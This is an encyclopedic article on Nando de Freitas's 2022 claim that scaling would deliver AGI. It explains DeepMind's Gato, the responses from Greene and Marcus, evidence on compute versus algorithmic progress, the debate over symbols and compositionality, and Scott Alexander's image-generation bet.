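# Nando de Freitas's posts on X and his 2022 claim that "The Game is Over" for AI scaling

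## De Freitas, Gato and the article he was answering

On 12 May 2022 DeepMind, the London AI company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, announced Gato, a single neural network that could carry out hundreds of tasks. The next day the journalist Tristan Greene published an article taking Gato as a sign that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was a very long way off. AGI means AI at least as capable and wide-ranging as human intelligence, and there is no agreed test for it. Nando de Freitas, a machine learning researcher who worked at DeepMind for about ten years and had helped to build Gato, replied to Greene on Twitter (now X) on 14 May. He wrote that only problems of scale stood between existing AI and AGI. Scaling means improving a model by increasing its size, its training data and the computation used to train it.

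De Freitas earned two degrees at the University of the Witwatersrand and then, in 2000, a doctorate at Cambridge with a thesis on Bayesian methods for neural networks. He was a professor at the University of British Columbia from 2001 and at Oxford from 2013 to 2017. He joined DeepMind in 2014, when it bought Dark Blue Labs, an Oxford spin-off, and later ran a team that made tools for generating audio and images. In 2016 he and Scott Reed, later the Gato paper's first author, published a paper on a neural network that ran simple programs, such as one for sorting a list. In September 2024 he joined Microsoft AI as a vice president.

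### How Gato works

DeepMind's announcement of 12 May 2022, *A Generalist Agent*, briefly outlines the system, and the paper of the same name, by Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022), gives the full account. The paper lists de Freitas as last author, and its contributions note credits him with overseeing the project from its inception.

Gato is a transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models. A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens, which are small units of data, and computes the probability of each possible next token. In a language model, the tokens are words or pieces of words. Gato's designers also turned camera images, joystick presses and motor commands into tokens, so Gato could play a game the same way a language model finishes a sentence, by predicting the next token.

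Each kind of data has its own conversion rule. Text is split into pieces from a vocabulary of 32,000, each with its own integer from 0 to 31,999. Button presses become integers from 0 to 1,023. These ranges overlap, so the same integer can stand for a piece of a word in one sequence and a button in another. For a continuous quantity, such as the turning force on a robot's joint, the designers scale the value to between −1 and 1, divide that range into 1,024 equal bins and add 32,000 to the bin's number. A scaled value of 0.3 falls into bin 665, counting from zero, and becomes token 32,665. The designers cut images into squares of 16 by 16 pixels, and a small network turns each square into a list of numbers, rather than an integer, that takes one place in the sequence.

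At every moment of a task, what the agent observes comes first, then a separator, then what the agent does. Suppose a game has a screen of 80 by 64 pixels, an image size that Reed and colleagues use as an illustration. The screen yields five squares across and four down, so one moment of play looks like this:

square 1, square 2, … square 20, separator, button 3

That makes 22 tokens. The next 22 hold the new screen and the next button, and so on to the end of the game. In general, if each moment has *k* text tokens, *m* image squares, *n* other readings and *A* action tokens, then *T* moments take up

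L = T(k + m + n + 1 + A)

tokens, where the 1 is the separator. Gato can take in 1,024 tokens at a time, which is 46 complete moments of this game. Larger images cost far more. Some observations take over a hundred tokens each, and then the window covers only a handful of moments.

Training consists of guessing the next token over and over and adjusting the network so that its guesses improve. The quantity that training drives down is

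L(θ, B) = − Σ_b Σ_l m(b, l) · log p_θ(s_l | s_1, …, s_{l−1})

Here θ stands for the network's adjustable numbers, B for a batch of sequences, and p_θ for the probability the network gave the token that came next. If the network gave button 3 a probability of 0.5, that token adds 0.69 to the total; at 0.9 it adds 0.11. The factor m is 1 for text and actions and 0 for everything else, so Gato is trained to predict which button an expert pressed after a screen like this one, but not what the screen will show next.

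The experts were mostly other programs. DeepMind had trained a specialist for each simulated task by reinforcement learning, in which a system acts and receives rewards for good outcomes, and had recorded its play. Reed and colleagues kept the episodes that reached at least 80% of the specialist's best sustained score. Gato learned only by imitating this fixed record, not by trial and error. Its designers chose this method for simplicity and saw no reason in principle why a similar system could not also use reinforcement learning.

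Many tasks share the same robot or simulated room, so the first image alone may not show what the agent should do there. For a quarter of the training sequences, the team therefore added a stretch of another episode of the same task at the start. Half of these stretches came from the end of the episode, where the goal is visible. To set Gato a task after training, a researcher gives it a demonstration as a prompt, followed by the first observation. The network produces action tokens one at a time, the game or robot carries out the action, the new observation is added to the sequence, and the process repeats.

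### What Gato could do

Gato was small by the standards of 2022, with 1.18 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), against 540 billion in PaLM, a text model Google published the same year. The team kept it that small so it could run fast enough to control a real robot arm. Training took about four days.

The headline figure was 604 tasks, which matches the paper's count of 596 control tasks plus eight collections of text and images. The tasks were somewhat less varied than that number suggests, because 254 of the control tasks came from a single suite of simulated 3D environments. Reed and colleagues found that Gato scored above 50 on more than 450 of the 604 tasks, or about three quarters, on a scale where 0 is random play and 100 is the specialist's score. Gato had trained on these tasks, and 50 is a modest threshold. It matched or beat the average human score in 23 Atari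 games. With a real robot arm, it stacked blocks of unfamiliar shapes in 50.2% of attempts, about the same as the 49% achieved by an earlier system built only for that task.

Gato was weak at language. The team described its chat as often superficial or factually wrong, and the unselected sample captions they published include "Man biting a kite while standing on a construction site".

The experiment most relevant to the argument about scale compared versions of Gato with 79 million, 364 million and 1.18 billion parameters. The researchers averaged the scores within each family of tasks, then across the families, and tracked that average during training. After the same amount of training data, the larger model always did better. This is evidence for scaling, but it is limited because the experiment used only three sizes and all the tasks were in the training data.

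The team also trained a network of Gato's full size on Atari games alone. It beat the average human in 44 games, compared with 23 for Gato. Reed and colleagues took the gap as a hint that a bigger Gato would do better. The gap also shows how much performance a network of fixed size can lose when it is trained on hundreds of tasks.

New tasks were a harder test, and the results were mixed. Reed and colleagues had hoped that a demonstration in the prompt would be enough, but in early trials on unfamiliar environments they saw no significant gain from prompting, which they attributed largely to the short context window. They then tried fine-tuning, training the model further on a small number of examples of the new task. To test whether Gato's broad training helped, they kept four tasks out of the training data and compared versions of the 364-million-parameter model whose initial training data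 differed.

| New task | Effect of earlier training |
| --- | --- |
| Swinging a pole upright | Training on everything helped most; text and images alone gave no benefit |
| Assembling parts with a simulated arm | Training on everything helped most, by a smaller margin; text and images alone did harm |
| Collecting apples in a 3D room | Training on similar rooms was already enough; text and images helped too |
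| Boxing, an Atari game | No benefit; a network that started from nothing seemed to do better |

The researchers' guess about boxing was that the game looks too unlike the rest of the data for anything to carry over.

The best result came from the robot arm. In all of Gato's stacking data, the arm put a red block on a blue one. The team recorded 500 demonstrations of a person steering the arm to put blue on green, which took under three hours, and fine-tuned Gato on them along with some simulated examples. Gato then succeeded in 60% of attempts, compared with 0.5% for a network trained only on the blue-on-green data, so something from the earlier training had clearly carried over. In simulated stacking of unfamiliar shapes, larger versions of Gato generally needed fewer demonstrations to adapt, and the smallest did clearly worse.

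At the end of the paper, Reed and colleagues wrote that they expected performance on every task, including dialogue, to rise with parameters, data and computation, and that by scaling up and refining the same basic approach "we can build a useful general-purpose agent". De Freitas later said something similar on Twitter, but added a claim about AGI.

Other researchers were more reserved. *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop*, published in October 2022, called Gato the first big attempt at a unified model for agents that act in physical or simulated spaces, but said it did not yet get the full benefit of sharing one network. Gato's successors changed its method rather than only making it larger. *Making Universal Policies Universal* (2025) still ranks Gato as the agent trained on the most diverse set of decision-making tasks, and says researchers began to build on models that already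 handle text and images because training such agents from scratch was costly. *From Multimodal LLMs to Generalist Embodied Agents* (2024) takes that approach. Its agent starts as a language model that can also read images, learns from demonstrations as Gato did, and then goes through reinforcement learning, because imitation alone had left it poor at recovering from its own mistakes.

### Greene's article

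Greene edited the futurism pages of The Next Web, a technology news site. On 13 May 2022 he published *DeepMind's astounding new 'Gato' AI makes me fear humans will never achieve AGI*. He called Gato arguably the most impressive system of its kind yet. But DeepMind, he complained, had worked towards AGI for over a decade, and OpenAI, the maker of the text model GPT-3, since 2015. He thought they had only two similar systems to show for it, and that neither was a step towards AGI.

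The article's writer centrally argued that Gato was more like a games console that can store 600 different games than a game that a person can play in 600 different ways. He called it "a bunch of pre-trained, narrow models bundled neatly". He cited Mike Cook of the research collective Knives and Paintbrushes, who had told another news site that writing text and steering a robot seem very different to people, but that for a system like Gato the difference is not much greater than that between English and Python code. Cook said an outsider might wrongly suppose that Gato could also make a cup of tea or easily learn another fifty tasks.

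Gato is one network that uses the same weights (its parameters) for every task, so it is wrong to describe its machinery as a bundle of narrow models. Reed and colleagues distinguished between reusing one design for many separately trained networks and training a single network for everything. Greene's comparison to a console with 600 games can still describe Gato's behaviour if learning one task doesn't help with the next. Boxing fits that comparison well, but blue-on-green doesn't, because training on other tasks helped Gato there, whereas owning 600 games doesn't make a console any better at the 601st.

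Greene also defined AGI as a system that could do or learn whatever a person can, given the same access, and said the first problem to solve was building one that could learn new things without training. Gato failed that test. It needed 500 demonstrations and a change to its weights to stack the blocks in a new order, and showing it a demonstration in the prompt had not helped with unfamiliar environments. The objection was weaker against the field as a whole, because by 2022 large text models could already pick up many text tasks from a few examples in the prompt, with no further training. Whether scaling up Gato and giving it a longer context window would have done the same for games and robots was an open question.

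Greene was vaguer about timing in his article than in its headline. He declined to say "never" and wrote only that AGI now seemed unlikely "in our lifetimes". Three weeks later, in *The Long Uncertain Road to Artificial General Intelligence*, Greene (2022) put his best guess at the early-to-mid 2100s and said that getting there would take an entirely new conceptual approach to machine learning. By then de Freitas had already posted his thread of 14 May, which Greene, in his follow-up for The Next Web, described as a response to his article. De Freitas did not name Greene in the thread, which began with the words "Someone's opinion article" and went on to declare the game over.

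## The claim that only problems of scale remained

De Freitas opened his thread with "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!" and then listed eight things that still needed work, ending the list with an ellipsis. The Next Web reprinted the thread in full.

| Item | Meaning | Bearing on Gato |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "bigger" | More parameters | Larger versions of Gato scored higher |
| "safer" | Less likely to cause harm | A wrong token could move a real robot arm |
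| "compute efficient" | The same performance from less computation | Savings could pay for a larger model |
| "faster at sampling" | Producing output tokens more quickly | A robot cannot wait long for its next command |
| "smarter memory" | Keeping and finding information from further back | Gato took in only 1,024 tokens at a time |
| "more modalities" | More kinds of input and output | Gato had no sound |
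| "INNOVATIVE DATA" | New kinds or sources of training data | Most of Gato's experts were other programs |
| "on/offline" | Learning while acting, as well as from a fixed record | Gato learned only from a fixed record |

In the second post, de Freitas called these items "scaling challenges" and wrote that solving them "is what will deliver AGI". He said that they needed research, giving S4 "for greater memory" as his one example, and that philosophy about symbols was not needed.

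S4, short for structured state space sequence model, came from Albert Gu, Karan Goel and Christopher Ré at Stanford in 2021. It avoids a cost of the transformer, which compares each token with every earlier one. A full window of 1,024 tokens takes about half a million comparisons, and a window ten times as long takes a hundred times as many. S4 instead carries forward a summary of fixed size, a list of numbers x, and updates it with each new input u:

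x_k = A·x_{k−1} + B·u_k

The output at each step depends on x_k. If x were a single number and A were 0.9, an input would keep 35% of its weight after ten steps and almost none after a hundred. The real A is a matrix, and Gu and his colleagues chose its entries so that the summary as a whole keeps an outline of a very long sequence of past inputs. An input sequence ten times as long takes roughly ten times as much computation. But a fixed-size summary loses details that a transformer could still look up.

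De Freitas ended by writing that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, "is right", adding a cat emoji but no explanation. He said Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, was right too. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton described how researchers in fields such as chess, Go and speech recognition kept building human knowledge into their programs, and how general methods that could use more computation kept overtaking those programs. De Freitas called the lesson "rather sweet" and said he had learned it a decade earlier from Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network researcher then at Google.

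### A strong reading and a weak one

The thread can support two different claims. On the strong reading, making existing kinds of model larger is enough for AGI. The opening exclamations suggest this. On the weak reading, AGI needs no new paradigm, only larger models plus research on efficiency, memory, data and safety. The list and the remark that research is needed both support this reading. S4 is the clearest evidence for it, because S4 replaces the transformer's central mechanism rather than just making the transformer bigger.

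De Freitas got from one claim to the other by applying the word "scale" to a list in which only the first item is plainly about size. That makes the weak reading hard to refute, since almost any advance in training could count as "data" or "on/offline". It still excludes the view that AGI will require ideas taken from the study of human thought, such as explicit rules for handling symbols.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had long argued for such ideas, responded immediately. In *The New Science of Alt Intelligence*, he called de Freitas's position "Scaling-Uber-Alles" but admitted that the name was not entirely fair, because de Freitas "knows full well" that size alone would not be enough. He complained that the list contained almost nothing from psychology, linguistics or philosophy. Later in 2022, Marcus defined the position, which people had begun to call scaling maximalism, as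 the view that AGI might come from larger scale without fundamental innovation. This definition is close to the weak reading. Marcus also wrote that de Freitas had never replied to him.

The press preferred the strong reading and added a timetable, though the thread contains no date. Greene wrote in The Next Web that, according to de Freitas, humanity was on the verge of solving AGI "within our lifetimes", and other reports described human-level AI as close. De Freitas also reportedly said that machines were still far from passing a Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation. Someone who thinks that can believe the route to AGI is known, but can hardly believe that AGI is close. The thread's only reference to safety is the word "safer".

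### The objections of 2022

Murray Shanahan, a scientist at DeepMind, wrote that he saw "very little in Gato" to suggest that scaling alone would lead to human-level generalisation, and Marcus quoted him with approval. Gato's failure to pick up unfamiliar tasks from a prompt mostly supports Shanahan's doubt. The best reply is that larger versions of Gato generally needed fewer demonstrations to learn to stack new shapes, though that does not show that size is enough. But Shanahan's doubt was about scaling *alone*, so it does not count against the weak reading of the claim.

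It was also unclear whether one network trained on everything beats several trained separately. On Atari the specialised network had won. A defender of scale can plausibly argue that a larger Gato would have had room for every task, but nobody at DeepMind reported training one. The blue-on-green stacking result is a stronger argument for the single network, because the wider training helped on that task.

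Marcus's central objection was that past success on a few problems with one strategy does not guarantee future success on all of them, especially when the typical errors had not changed since 1988. He later compared the trend to Ponzi schemes, which also rise until they collapse, and to Moore's law, which did not take computing as far as some had hoped.

He was right that a trend is not a law, but that is true of every extrapolation, and some trends have proved more dependable than others. Pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, is one of the more dependable ones. Jared Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, the first stage of training. Researchers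 have had much less success predicting which abilities will appear at which loss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody on Earth had managed it.

By late 2022 Marcus had three more specific warnings, and he thought that any one of them, if borne out, would force a change of paradigm:

- **Data.** William Merrill, Alex Warstadt and Tal Linzen had offered a proof that the language models of the day could not extract meaning from text without an infeasible amount of it. Marcus conceded that the proof made too many assumptions to be "taken as gospel".
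- **Computing power.** A manuscript by Miguel Solano, which Marcus was helping to write, estimated that scaling up on BIG-bench, a large collection of tests, would take over a quarter of the electricity the United States used in 2022.
- **Tasks that do not scale.** Laura Ruis and colleagues had tested whether models grasp implied meaning, for instance that "I wore gloves" answers "no" to a question about leaving fingerprints. The best model scored 80.6%, and for most models size made little difference.

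The last of these was the most direct evidence against the strong reading, although one year's models cannot establish the limit of what scaling can achieve. The electricity estimate depends on how much computation each gain requires, and that amount has since fallen a great deal.

Patel and Han (2026) tested the contribution of data in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building and training a language model and a public collection of text. They trained small models on combinations of the two and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Newer data cut the computation needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and newer recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. This seems to support de Freitas's emphasis on data, which he wrote in capital letters. However, Patel and Han suspect that large models gain less from careful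 filtering because they have capacity to spare. Their results also don't resolve Marcus's worry, since the supply of internet text is limited and they did not test whether text generated by models can make up the shortfall.

### Separating compute from algorithms

The strong reading implies that most progress should come from more computation. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, make it possible to put rough numbers on this. They combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into a single scale of capability. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of March 2023, comes out at 1.60 and GPT-5, from 2025, at 2.65. They then relate a model's capability C to F, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it:

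C = k·log F + b

The logarithm is natural. The factor k is the gain from a proportional increase in computation, and b covers everything else, including better designs, data and training methods. Ho and colleagues estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models within each family were built in the same way but with different amounts of computation. The estimates averaged 0.168.

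Capability at the frontier rose by about 0.55 units a year, and b rose by about 0.297. The rest is the share of compute:

algorithms: 0.297 ÷ 0.55 = 54%

compute: (0.55 − 0.297) ÷ 0.55 = 46%

The compute share corresponds to multiplying training computation by e^(0.253/0.168), or about 4.5, every year. The algorithmic share corresponds to needing about a sixth as much computation each year for the same result. GPT-5 is 1.05 units above GPT-4. Under the strong reading, with b frozen at its 2023 level, reaching GPT-5 would have taken e^(1.05/0.168), or roughly 500, times the computation that went into GPT-4.

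These figures are uncertain. The Llama families gave quite different values of k, and Ho and colleagues put the yearly algorithmic gain anywhere between 0.1 and 0.5 units, so the share due to algorithms could be anywhere from a fifth to nine tenths. The two yearly rates also come from slightly different sets of models. More fundamentally, compute and algorithms are not really separate. Patel and Han argue that better model designs were valuable mainly because they made larger amounts of computation usable, for example by keeping training from breaking down at large scale. An engineer who does that advances both algorithms and scaling, and this is the kind of work the weak reading calls for.

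All of this began before the thread. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) found that between 2012 and 2023 the computation needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, falling by a factor of 2.8 a year.

Anthropic's disclosures of December 2026 add to the evidence for the importance of algorithms. Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the recent growth in capabilities, though he still ranked compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports his colleague Sam McCandlish as saying that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, noted that the largest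 Claude models may have used more. Even 10²⁶ operations is a lot of compute, about 40 times the 2.5 × 10²⁴ used to train Google's PaLM, a very large model for 2022.

### Pretraining and what came after it

The term b combines everything that isn't computation. Figures from OpenAI help to separate its parts because they cover only pretraining, the stage before reinforcement learning in which a model learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, reports the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, measured on the company's own code.

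The loss is essentially what Gato's designers minimised, averaged over all tokens. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. At those losses, the models typically gave the correct next token a probability of 37%, 40% and 47% respectively.

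Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.2 came almost three years after GPT-4, yet its pretraining loss was hardly better. He attributes OpenAI's progress in those years almost entirely to later training and to reasoning models, which learn through reinforcement learning to work through a problem in writing before they answer. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149.

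Ho and colleagues' scale, which uses different units, allows a comparison between the gains from reasoning and from size. GPT-4o scores 1.77 on it. GPT-4.5, which Mowshowitz singles out as a larger model, scores 2.09, and o3 at its high setting scores 2.51. The larger model gained 0.32 units over GPT-4o, and the reasoning model gained 0.74. This comparison is crude because the models differ in other ways and reinforcement learning also uses plenty of computation, but the broader trend is consistent with it. Epoch AI, the research group to which several of Ho's co-authors belong, dates a near-doubling in the pace of progress to April 2024 in *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, roughly when reasoning models and reinforcement learning became prominent. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of a speed-up on three of four measures and likewise credited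 reasoning models.

The strong reading holds up poorly, because for most of three years the largest gains at the leading laboratory came from something other than a bigger version of the same model. Whether the weak reading holds depends on what counts as a new paradigm. Ho and colleagues call reasoning models a "paradigm shift", which would make it false. But reinforcement learning was decades old in 2022, had trained Gato's own experts, and fits naturally under "on/offline". It also needed a trained model to work on. Pachocki describes most AI methods as ways of harnessing the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. On balance the weak reading survives, partly because it allows so much. De Freitas had the important ingredient on his list, though he didn't single it out from the other seven in the thread.

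Progress in pretraining then picked up again. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the AI evaluation organisation METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the data as proof that pretraining never hit a plateau. He would also like to see the loss plotted against training computation instead of dates. Without that, nobody outside OpenAI can say how much of the drop came from scale.

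On one account, given in *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problems, applied two years of accumulated research at once and used computing capacity it had previously been unable to use. If so, scale and research together produced the jump. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the jump is a measurement artefact, and that OpenAI admits its test set is small. Two indices of model capabilities also show no matching break. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they turn extra output tokens into better results.

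### Marcus, Sutskever and Sutton in 2025

In December 2025, two months before the loss began its steep fall, Marcus's *“Scale Is All You Need” is dead* declared the argument won. His evidence was that prominent researchers at NeurIPS, the field's largest conference, had come to share his doubts, and that companies, including 95% of those in an MIT study, were seeing little return on AI. Opinion and profits are weak evidence of whether models will keep improving, and models improved quickly in the following year.

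His target had also shifted, from the idea of AGI without fundamental innovation in 2022 to the idea of reaching general intelligence "simply by 'scaling' large language models". The second is the strong reading, and the record largely supports his criticism of it. The record gives less support to his remedy, a turn to neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit symbols, and to models of the world and of cause and effect. The gains that Ho, Mowshowitz and Kaplan describe came mainly from reinforcement learning, better data and better pretraining.

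Sutskever and Sutton, both of whom de Freitas had called right, were by then sceptical of the strong reading. Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling and that the field was returning to an age of research, this time with very large computers. Sutton had deeper doubts. He had told Patel in September that language models imitate people instead of learning from the consequences of their own actions, and Marcus reports that Sutton's NeurIPS keynote expressed serious concerns about the current approach. Sutton was unsure whether language models illustrate the bitter lesson, because they take in enormous amounts of human knowledge as well as using enormous computation, and he expected systems that learn from experience to overtake them. The objection to imitation also applies to Gato, which learned entirely that way.

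## The claim that large networks need no theory of symbols

In his second post, de Freitas wrote that AGI did not need "philosophy about symbols". He called symbols "tools in the world" and said big networks "have no issue creating them and manipulating them". Symbols here are discrete tokens such as words, digits and algebraic letters. Symbol manipulation means reasoning by applying explicit rules to them, as algebra and computer programs do. De Freitas named nobody in the post, but The Next Web remarked that mentioning symbols and AGI together was sure to draw a response from Marcus.

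The remark combines three claims: that networks can use symbols, that they can learn to do so without built-in rules, and that theory about symbols does not help anyone build such networks. Evidence for one need not support the others. For example, a pocket calculator can use symbols, but only because engineers built in the rules, not because it learned them.

### A network that learned to run programs

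De Freitas had worked on this problem himself. Reed and de Freitas (2015), in *Neural Programmer-Interpreters*, trained a network to carry out procedures such as adding long numbers and sorting lists. Its core is an LSTM, a type of network that reads a sequence one step at a time and carries a memory forward. Beside the core sits a table of programs. Each row holds a key, which identifies a program, and a list of numbers that the core reads while running it. At each step the core computes

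h_t = f(s_t, p_t, h_{t−1})

Here s_t encodes what the network can currently see, p_t is the entry for the program it is running, and h_{t−1} is its memory of the previous step. From h_t the core produces the probability that the current program has finished, the inputs for the next program, and a key k_t. The system then calls the program i whose stored key K_i matches best:

i* = argmax_i (K_i · k_t)

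Once the probability that a program has finished passes 0.5, control returns to the program that called it. The system tracks these calls on a stack, as ordinary programming languages do.

To sort the list 9, 2, 5, the sorting program calls a subprogram that sweeps two pointers along the list. At each position, a smaller subprogram compares two neighbours and swaps them if they are in the wrong order. The first sweep turns the list into 2, 9, 5 and then 2, 5, 9. Two more sweeps change nothing, and the program stops when a third pointer, which counts the sweeps, reaches the end.

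Reed and de Freitas trained the network on records of every call in the sorting procedure, where most researchers would have given it only the unsorted list and the answer. They used 64 records for each list length from 2 to 20, or 1,216 in all. The network could sort lists of up to 60 numbers, while an ordinary LSTM with the same number of layers and units failed beyond 25. At about 60, the pointers began to take the wrong number of steps, which suggested that the network's weakness was counting. The network also sorted lists of 20 numbers almost perfectly after 8 examples, while the ordinary LSTM needed more than 250.

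The network generalized even further on addition. After training on sums of up to 20 digits, it made no errors on sums of 3,000 digits, the longest the researchers tried. An ordinary network also did surprisingly well, reaching just over 2,000 digits, but only after the researchers reversed the numbers and lined them up so that it could work through one column at a time.

These results support the claim that networks can use symbols more strongly than the claim that networks need nothing built in. The network learned when to swap two numbers, but its designers gave it the program table, the stack and the pointers, and broke the task into subprograms for it. That breakdown is a piece of theory about symbols, borrowed from computer science, and it made a large difference. Gato has no program table or stack, and by 2022 de Freitas was betting that a big enough network could do without them.

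### Marcus and the red cube

Marcus replied that the remark about symbols "misses both history and reality". He said that many neural network enthusiasts had spent decades arguing against symbols, and that DALL-E 2, OpenAI's new image generator, could not reliably draw "a red cube on top of a blue cube".

The prompt "a red cube on top of a blue cube" has the same words as "a blue cube on top of a red cube", in a different arrangement. A system that registers which words are present, but little about how they fit together, will combine red, blue and cubes in whatever way looks plausible. Compositionality is the principle that the meaning of a whole depends on its parts and on how they combine. A symbolic program has this property almost automatically. It can represent the scene as on(red cube, blue cube) and apply one rule that places the first object above the second. The same rule works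 for a teapot on a giraffe, even if nobody has ever drawn one.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn had made the general argument in 1988. According to Infinite Faculty's *Symbols, neural networks, and mathematical intelligence*, they held that anyone who understands one sentence can also understand another with the same grammar and equally familiar words. They thought this was because people represent sentences in a way that preserves their structure. They concluded that a neural network could account for higher thought only by implementing a symbolic system.

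In *Did GoogleAI Just Snooker One of Silicon Valley's Sharpest Minds?*, Marcus (2022) gave better evidence than a single prompt. He cited Winoground, a test in which a model must match two images to two captions that use the same words in a different order, such as "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants". People scored about 90%, while none of the models its designers tested did much better than chance. He also cited Minerva, a Google model that could multiply two-digit numbers but failed completely on four-digit ones, and concluded that it had no abstract idea of multiplication.

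His case for building rules in was partly practical. He argued that nearly all the world's software still depends on knowledge that people have written into it. He also doubted that any pure deep learning system could match Flash Fill, a conventional program that completes a spreadsheet column after seeing one example. This is a good argument for keeping symbolic programs, but a weaker one for putting them inside the network, since a network can use a spreadsheet just as a person can.

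Marcus acknowledged that an older OpenAI model did better than DALL-E 2 on the cube prompt. The older model was also a neural network, so the failure was not common to all neural networks. People may also be less systematic than Fodor and Pylyshyn supposed. Infinite Faculty reports that adults who have just learned something new may give the systematic answer only 70–90% of the time, and argues that this is why they need pencil and paper.

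### Implied meaning

Understanding what a speaker means takes more than parsing the sentence correctly. Ruis, Khan and colleagues (2022) tested language models on this in *Large language models are not zero-shot communicators*, using 600 short exchanges in which the reply implies yes or no. In one, Esther invites Juan to a party on Friday and he answers that he has to work. The researchers gave each model two versions of the exchange, one ending "which means no" and the other "which means yes", and counted the model as correct if it assigned the right version a higher probability. They did this with six wordings of the prompt. Guessing would score 50%, and people averaged 86.2%.

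Most models scored around 60%. The best score without examples was 72.3%, and 30 solved examples in the prompt raised the top score to the 80.6% that Marcus quoted. On exchanges that depend on context, like the one about the party, the best model scored 74.4%, compared with 83.2% for people. In most families of models, greater size made no difference or lowered scores, and the 1.3-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 beat the 175-billion-parameter one. Ruis and colleagues thought it unlikely that further scaling alone would help much, and Marcus wrote that a plateau at 80% on even one important task might be enough to defeat the case for scaling.

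The strongest models in the test were those OpenAI had fine-tuned to follow instructions, using a method it had not published. Ruis and colleagues suspected that this training explained the gap, and a later version of their paper includes "Fine-Tuning Strategy Matters" in its title. If they were right, a different kind of training helped most, which counts against relying on size alone but doesn't support built-in rules.

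Later models have come closer to people, but the newer studies use different material, so their figures can't be compared directly with the 80.6%. *Implicature in Interaction* (2025) compared how five models and a group of people interpreted the same messages. For messages that express a feeling or a judgement, GPT-4's answers fit the human ones with an R² of 0.97, where 1 would be a perfect fit, and the smaller models did worse overall. But *DRInQ* (Arai and Ren, 2026), which kept the wording of a question fixed while changing the situation around it, found recent models still unreliable when the meaning depends on social cues.

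### The bet on image generators

The blogger Scott Alexander disagreed with Marcus about DALL-E 2's mistakes and expected ordinary progress to fix them. One of his readers, Vitor, replied that truly solving the problem seemed "AI-complete", meaning about as hard as building human-level AI. In June 2022 they bet $100 on it, on terms set out in Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*. On 1 June 2025, the best available model would draw ten images for each of five prompts, including a child riding a llama with a bell on its tail and an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick. Alexander would win if, for at least three prompts, at least one of the ten images was right in every detail. The writer Gwern would settle any dispute.

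DALL-E 2 had tended to put the lipstick on the astronaut. Three months later, Alexander obtained images from Google's Imagen and claimed victory in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. His readers objected that the images were still not quite right. Staff at Surge AI, a company that evaluates models, graded the images and passed only the cat in a top hat. They thought the llama's bell looked more like a globe and the red basketball was closer to orange. Alexander withdrew his claim to have won the bet.

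| Date | Model | Prompts passed, out of 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 3 according to Alexander, 1 according to Surge AI |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 according to Alexander |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 |

The marking was subjective. *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3* gave Imagen 3 four out of five. The terms were also generous. As Marcus complained in 2022, five questions is a tiny sample, ten attempts at each is a lot, and Alexander had tried several models and reported the best. A model that draws each scene correctly only one time in ten has a 65% chance of at least one success in ten attempts, so it would win the bet about three times in four.

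By June 2025 this mattered much less, because GPT-4o got all five scenes right on the first attempt. Gwern agreed that Alexander had won. Marcus, in *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap*, agreed too, but denied that GPT-4o had mastered compositionality. The five prompts had been public for three years, and a company could have trained its model on similar ones. Marcus asked GPT-4o for five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a three-headed bear and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels. It failed four times in a row. In one image, the person had two arms, the bear had two heads and the bicycle had one wheel. Marcus predicted that such failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027.

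Alexander had himself found a prompt that GPT-4o could not quite manage, which asked for a fox with lipstick, a basketball, a newspaper with a specified headline, and a raven with a key in its mouth. He compared the failure to a person trying to remember a long instruction after hearing it once.

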